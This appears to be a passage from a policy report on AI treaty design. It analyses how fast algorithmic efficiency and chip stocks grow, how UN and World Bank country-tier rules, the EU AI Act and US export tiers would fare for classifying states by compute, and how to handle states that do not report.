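Even an accurate, current compute figure can put a state in the wrong tier. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with fewer operations, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations corresponds to a more capable model every year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and then related capability C to training compute F:

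C = k × ln(F) + b

The constant k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, whose models differ in size but share the same algorithms and data within each family. The estimates of k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

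The estimate is very uncertain. The estimated gain was 4 times a year for one Llama family and 20 times for another, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the highest results but had no strong reason to exclude them. They also had to assume that algorithms improve equally fast for small and large training runs, because they lacked the data to test this.

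Older estimates are lower. The table applies each to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| *International AI Safety Report* | 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

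Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) took its figure from several fields, including language and game-playing. The estimates cover different tasks and periods, so they do not prove that progress has sped up, but even at the lowest estimate, the capability reachable under a fixed compute threshold would rise a lot within a few years.

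Anthropic's disclosure is separate evidence that the improvement is large. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because the Grok 4 figure is an outside estimate and could be too high. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

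Growth in chips and growth in algorithmic efficiency multiply together, as Hernandez and Brown pointed out. If a state's chip stock grows 2.5-fold in a year and its algorithms become six times as efficient, its effective training compute grows 15-fold, doubling about every three months. A chip count measures only the first factor. Better algorithms also make it easier to train a model of a given capability on a small, unmonitored cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute, or start with a very large share of it.

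Two models with the same total training compute can also differ in capability, depending on how their developers divided it between initial training and reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 model probably took less than a tenth as much compute as the initial training of GPT-4o, yet each operation of reasoning training seems to have improved the results far more.

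It is not obvious whether a treaty should raise or lower its compute threshold in response. Epoch AI warns that as training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers so many models that regulators must either cope with the number or raise the threshold. Raising it would keep the number of models manageable but exempt increasingly capable ones. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has favoured a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the one it first supported.

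Moving the line also would not make it equally strict for every state. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. A state whose developers had the best algorithms could stay below the line while other states crossed it with weaker models.

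## The country rules applied to AI tiers

If an AI treaty copied the UN's timetable, a state whose compute doubled every nine months could increase its compute 256-fold between first qualifying for a higher tier and taking on that tier's duties. Openness rules, such as showing a government its data before a decision, would work for compute much as they do for income.

### Each rule run on a state's compute

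The table compares a country whose income per person grows 5 percent a year with a state whose stock of AI chips doubles every nine months, the latest estimate of the doubling time for the world's stock.

| Country rule | Compute | Income |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank group on its first day, figure 12 months old | True level is 2.5 times the figure | 1.05 times |
| World Bank group on its last day, figure 24 months old | 6.3 times | 1.10 times |
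| Three-year average, compared with the latest year | 52% of it | 95% of it |
| The same average on the date of a UN review | True level is 9 times the average | 1.14 times |
| Three years above a line before anything changes | Grows 16-fold | 1.16-fold |
| Two UN reviews plus three years to prepare | 256-fold | 1.34-fold |
| Two UN reviews plus five years to prepare | About 1,600-fold | 1.48-fold |
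| Time to use up a 20% margin | Ten weeks | 3.7 years |
| Time to cross a band as wide as the lower-middle-income group | 18 months | 28 years |

With a doubling time of nine months, the true level would be 2.5 times the recorded figure when data like the World Bank's annual snapshot are 12 months old, and 6.3 times when they are 24 months old. A treaty body could do somewhat better, because inspectors can count a stock of chips on one day, whereas income accrues over a whole year. A count on 31 December would be 6 months old on 1 July and 18 months old a year later, so the true level would be 1.6 times the count on the first date and 4.0 times on the second.

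If the latest year's compute is set at 1, the two earlier years are 0.40 and 0.16, and the three-year average is 0.52. The average is also out of date by the time the UN committee uses it. At the March 2024 review, the latest year in the average was 2022, whose midpoint was 20 months earlier. Compute would have grown 4.7-fold in those 20 months, so its level at the review would have been about 9 times the average (4.7 divided by 0.52).

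The two reviews are three years apart and three years of preparation follow, so a stock of chips that doubles every nine months would grow 256-fold over those six years. If a tier started at 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state with exactly that many at its first review would have 1.6 million at the second and 25.6 million when its duties began, which is more than the whole world had in January 2026. A three-year extension like the one Bangladesh and Nepal received would allow the stock to grow another 16-fold.

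Growth has slowed since 2023 and may slow further. But even if compute doubled only every 18 months, it would grow 16-fold in six years. Other states' compute would be growing too, so a state could multiply its own 256 times without gaining any share of the world total. That unchanged share would matter for a treaty meant to preserve a balance of power, but it would offer little reassurance if the treaty were meant to control what a state could build with a given amount of compute.

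A state growing this fast would cross a 20 percent margin in 0.26 doublings, or 2.4 months. It would seldom fall back below a line, so the margin would be useful only against data errors, whose size depends on who made the chips. Epoch AI's ranges for Nvidia chips mostly fit inside a 20 percent margin, but its range for Huawei chips does not.

AI tiers would have to be wide. The upper income limit of the World Bank's lower-middle-income group is 3.9 times the lower limit. A state's compute could grow through a tier of that width in 18 months, so the state could enter and leave the tier while the treaty body was still relying on a single annual figure.

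### How much faster the clock would have to run

Income growing 5 percent a year doubles in 14.2 years, 19 times as long as compute would take if it doubled every nine months. At that rate, compute figures would have to be between 19 and 39 days old to be as current as the World Bank's income figures, and the UN's three-year preparatory period would become about eight weeks. A state with a good register could count its chips that often, but few governments could pass laws and train inspectors in eight weeks.

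The treaty could instead start the preparation early, at a warning line set below the tier's threshold. The position of the line depends on how long a state needs:

| Time needed to prepare | Warning line, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% |
| 12 months | 40% |
| 18 months | 25% |
| 36 months | 6% |

A warning line can fail because one large data centre can carry a state past both lines at once. A duty to report when construction starts would give the treaty body at least a few months' warning, unless builders get faster. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take 12.

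How often a state has to report could also depend on how far it is from the threshold. At a nine-month doubling time, a state at 1 percent of the threshold needs five years to reach it, while one at 80 percent needs three months. Annual reports would be enough for the first state if it also had to report new construction. Most governments would then have very little reporting to do.

### When moving up late does the harm

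The LDC rules favour delay because leaving the list too early hurts the country itself, while leaving late only means that other countries grant it preferences for a few more years. In an AI treaty, moving up a tier would add duties meant to protect other states. A state that moved up too late would have a lot of compute but light duties, and much of the risk would fall on its neighbours.

A simple decision rule shows how much this changes. Let p be the probability that a state belongs in the higher tier, C the cost of putting it there wrongly, and H the harm of wrongly leaving it in the lower one. Moving the state up does less expected damage than leaving it if:

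p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + H)

The treaty body should be at least 90 percent sure before it acts if C is nine times H, while a 10 percent chance is enough if H is nine times C. Nobody has measured C or H for AI, and states would disagree about both. But the LDC rules make sense only if C is larger than H.

If the burden of proof were reversed, the treaty body would project a state's last count forward at the world's growth rate, and the state would have to show that it had grown less. Suppose the line is at 100,000 H100-equivalents and a state reported 50,000 a year ago. Its projected count would now be 126,000, so it would move up a tier unless it proved that it was still below the line. Even a state that had bought no chips would find this hard, because it could show inspectors the chips it has but could not easily prove that it has no others.

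Wrongly imposed duties also do harm. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. They accept that the treaty's inspections could leak sensitive information, and that its restrictions would mean giving up useful AI and would hurt industry and financial markets. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute showed that errors in this direction happen.

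A state might also leave the treaty. Finke argues that a signatory is more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty, and that an agreement would reach this point early if the parties could not halt AI development in each other's data centres. Finke was writing about limits on training and how they end, but the argument also applies to a tier that a state does not want. A state outside the treaty has no duties under it, so losing one powerful member could do more harm than several late moves between tiers.

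The MIRI draft gives states a reason to stay in the treaty. It lets only members own or run AI chips that could be dangerous if unsupervised, and it sets a presumption against selling any AI chips to outsiders. The threat of losing access to chips would be serious for a state that imports them. It would be weaker against China, which makes some of its own, and a treaty without China would achieve little.

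It seems best to reverse the burden of proof for only some duties. Reporting and inspection are relatively light duties and easy to end, so a modest chance that a state has crossed the threshold should be enough to trigger them. Limiting what its companies may train would do much more harm if imposed by mistake, so the treaty body could require better evidence for that and use the inspections to get it.

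### The EU's two-week rule

The European Union already puts the burden on developers, although its rule classifies AI models rather than states. Under its AI Act, developers have extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

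The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the legal text as of July 2026, sets out the procedure:

1. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.
2. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. If the arguments fall short, the model keeps the classification.
3. If a developer does not notify, the Commission can designate the model itself once it finds out.
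4. A developer whose model the Commission has designated on its own initiative, or after an alert from its scientific panel, can ask for reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons.
5. The Commission publishes a list of the classified models and keeps it up to date.

Moving up therefore takes days and moving down can take months, which is the opposite of the LDC rules. If compute doubles every nine months, it grows by about 4 percent in two weeks and 59 percent in six months.

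The Act requires notice once a developer learns that a model *will* meet the condition, which matters because large training runs can pass the threshold quickly. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. If the duty began only when a developer crossed the line, it could finish a much larger training run before its notice was due. Developers plan such runs in advance, so the Act makes them report on the basis of the plan.

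A treaty could not copy the EU's rule without changes. A developer knows how much compute it used, and the total for a finished model stays the same unless someone trains it further. A government has to collect figures from many companies, some of them foreign, and its total keeps changing. The EU can also enforce its rule through courts and fines, while no authority has comparable power over states.

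### The US country tiers of 2025

The United States has sorted countries into tiers for AI chips, but by political judgement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for export controls, set out the tiers in its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 19 members of the top tier, including the United States. The bottom tier contained Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia. Every other country went into the middle tier.

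This method gives every country a tier even when data are missing, because a country that nobody has assessed gets a default tier. It also ignores how much compute a country has, and it put Switzerland and Chad in the same tier.

According to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, the rule let a company based in a middle-tier country import, with authorisation, the equivalent of up to 100,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. The limits were meant to keep those countries at least twelve months behind what the most advanced models required.

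A schedule fixed in advance depends on the accuracy of the growth forecast behind it. The cap would have risen 3.2-fold in two years, but compute that doubles every nine months rises 6.3-fold in that time. If the gap had been 12 months at the end of 2025, it would have grown to about 21 months two years later without anyone deciding to widen it.

The tiers never took effect, because BIS withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". This was a new administration criticising its predecessor, so it is weak evidence of how those countries would have reacted. It does show that a label can itself become a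 diplomatic problem, as it did for Zimbabwe, which refused to join the LDC list. The US assigned countries to tiers without their agreement, whereas members of a treaty would have accepted the rules, even if they did not accept every result.

A newer US rule took effect much faster. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS filed it on 16 November 2026 and put it into effect three days later, whereas the 2025 rule had allowed companies 120 days to comply. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there will divert them.

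The 2026 rule also covers data centres abroad that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other embargoed countries. BIS (2026) says this is meant to stop such companies from getting round the limits on shipments by renting computing power. A treaty that counted chips only by location would need a similar provision.

### Reporting intervals in draft treaties

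Scher and colleagues' draft has the most detailed timetable of the recent proposals. It sets the same training limits for all members and has no tiers of states, although it gives the United States and China special powers. Its rules apply to any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Members would have 120 days to hand over a register of these clusters, and would then have to update it at least every 90 days. Before moving AI chips, they would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

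The notice of transfers matters more than the quarterly update. If the treaty body approves every movement, it can adjust its own total each time and use the 90-day register as a check. This almost eliminates the data lag for declared chips, though undeclared chips remain a problem at any reporting interval.

In an emergency, the draft would also let the head of its technical body immediately change a training threshold or the size of cluster that the rules cover. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. The World Bank has no similar procedure for correcting a country's income group when it knows in August that the group is wrong.

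Other proposals rely on triggers or cover only part of the problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would face audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause their work. ARI, a US advocacy group, wants American developers to report to the government every quarter on how far AI is automating their research, and to report any material change within four business days. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in a study of 86 treaties.

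The table shows how much a state's compute would grow during each interval if it doubled every nine months.

| Rule | Interval | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification of a model | 2 weeks | 4% |
| Scher and colleagues, emergency change | 30 days | 8% |
| Scher and colleagues, update of the register | 90 days | 26% |
| Scher and colleagues, first register | 120 days | 36% |
| Finke, notice of withdrawal | 4 months | 36% |
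| World Bank, new income groups | 12 months | 152% |

None of the AI intervals is longer than four months. They are similar in length even though they serve different purposes, which suggests that a quarterly schedule is a reasonable starting point. Only the EU's rule has legal force, so there is little experience to show whether governments could keep to such a schedule.

The thresholds in the MIRI draft have changed more slowly than chips have. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, requires monitoring above 10²² operations and bans training above 10²⁴, the same figures as in November 2025. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make models trained at these levels more capable, and their draft allows the technical body to adjust the thresholds.

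### Which country rules carry over

| Country rule | Result for AI tiers | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Published cut-off date | Carries over | Several dates a year |
| Ranked list of fallback sources | Carries over | Chip sales, customs and power records |
| Sharing data before a decision | Carries over | Other members see the data too |
| Public reason for each move | Carries over | Locations of sites stay secret |
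| Annual update and freeze | Needs a faster clock | Quarterly, with an emergency exception |
| Preparatory period | Needs a faster clock | Starts at a warning line |
| Two passes in a row | Needs a faster clock | Only for moving down, a quarter apart |
| Three-year average | Fails | Latest count instead |
| 20% margin before moving up | Fails | Margin for measurement error, on the way down |
| Three-year postponement on request | Fails | Short extension for single duties |

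A published cut-off date would settle each state's tier until the next count, but a government could then take delivery of chips the day after the cut-off. With quarterly dates, this would delay a change of tier by three months at most, and advance notice of transfers would expose it. A published threshold can also give a state a reason to split its chips into clusters just below it, which Scher and colleagues' draft forbids.

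The unit of measurement should be fixed as firmly as the date, because the choice of arithmetic precision can change how far one state leads another. The MIRI draft avoids much of this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 in 16-bit arithmetic and about the same in 8-bit arithmetic, where it is twice as fast. A chip without a fast 8-bit mode is therefore not at a disadvantage in the comparison.

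The UN Committee for Development Policy names a substitute source for some of its indicators, which prevents arguments over which source to use when a figure is missing. A ranked list of sources for compute might start with the state's own register, once inspectors have checked it, followed by manufacturers' sales records, customs data and independent estimates such as Epoch AI's. Members should agree on the order before they know which of them it favours.

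Sharing the data with the government concerned has the same weakness as in the LDC reviews, because a state whose chip count is understated would have no reason to complain. The MIRI draft addresses this by giving everything the technical body collects to the United States and China, which also run their own checks. Smaller members would want some access too, because otherwise two rivals would control the evidence against everyone else.

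A treaty body would need to explain tier changes publicly with more care than the World Bank takes, since the Bank's explanation of Togo's move left out a revision to GDP. The body could publish a state's total, the sources and the amount of any revision without revealing where the chips are. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under the 1991 START I treaty, keeping the coordinates and site diagrams of strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

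Requiring two passes in a row still makes sense when a state wants to move down a tier. A government could hide chips more easily for one count than for two, and waiting another quarter does it little harm. But the second count has to use new evidence.

### When a state's figures are missing

The World Bank can leave a country unclassified because other organisations decide for themselves how to treat it, as they did with Ethiopia. Under an AI treaty, a state's tier would determine its duties. An unclassified state would therefore have no duties unless the treaty provided otherwise, and a government with something to hide would do best to report nothing. Venezuela was unclassified for five years, and a state's compute could grow 100-fold in that time.

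Keeping the state in its last tier is better for a short gap. A state may miss one quarterly report because of a flood or a change of government, and one missed report allows growth of about 26 percent. Over a longer gap, the last tier could become as misleading as Venezuela's last income group. The rule would also reward a state that stopped reporting just before it crossed a tier threshold.

Moving the state to a higher tier removes that reward, and the existing AI rules tend to take a similar approach. Scher and colleagues' draft requires members to power off AI hardware if inspectors cannot verify its use, and it counts broken chips as working until someone certifies their destruction. But many states have few AI chips and no office to count them. A treaty that automatically put such states in a high tier would penalise them for weak statistics, as the early LDC reviews did with Angola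 and Kiribati, and would send inspectors where there is little to inspect.

The World Bank places a country by its range of possible incomes, and a treaty body could use the same method to tell the two kinds of state apart. Suppose a tier begins at 50,000 H100-equivalents. If sales and customs records show that a state that has not reported could have at most 500, it belongs in the lower tier whether it reports or not. If the records show only that it has between 20,000 and 60,000, the treaty body could assume it has 60,000 and apply the higher tier's reporting and inspection duties until the state proved it had fewer than 50,000.

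Outside evidence is good enough for this only if the tier thresholds are high. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Smugglers may also spread chips over many small sites. The estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China would fill more than six sites of 100,000 or 660 sites of 1,000, so the upper end of the range should allow for chips missing from the sales records.

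A workable rule would keep the last tier for one missed quarter, then use the top of the range. It would also need to include funding for help with counting, because a poor state may miss the deadline for the same reason its national accounts are late.
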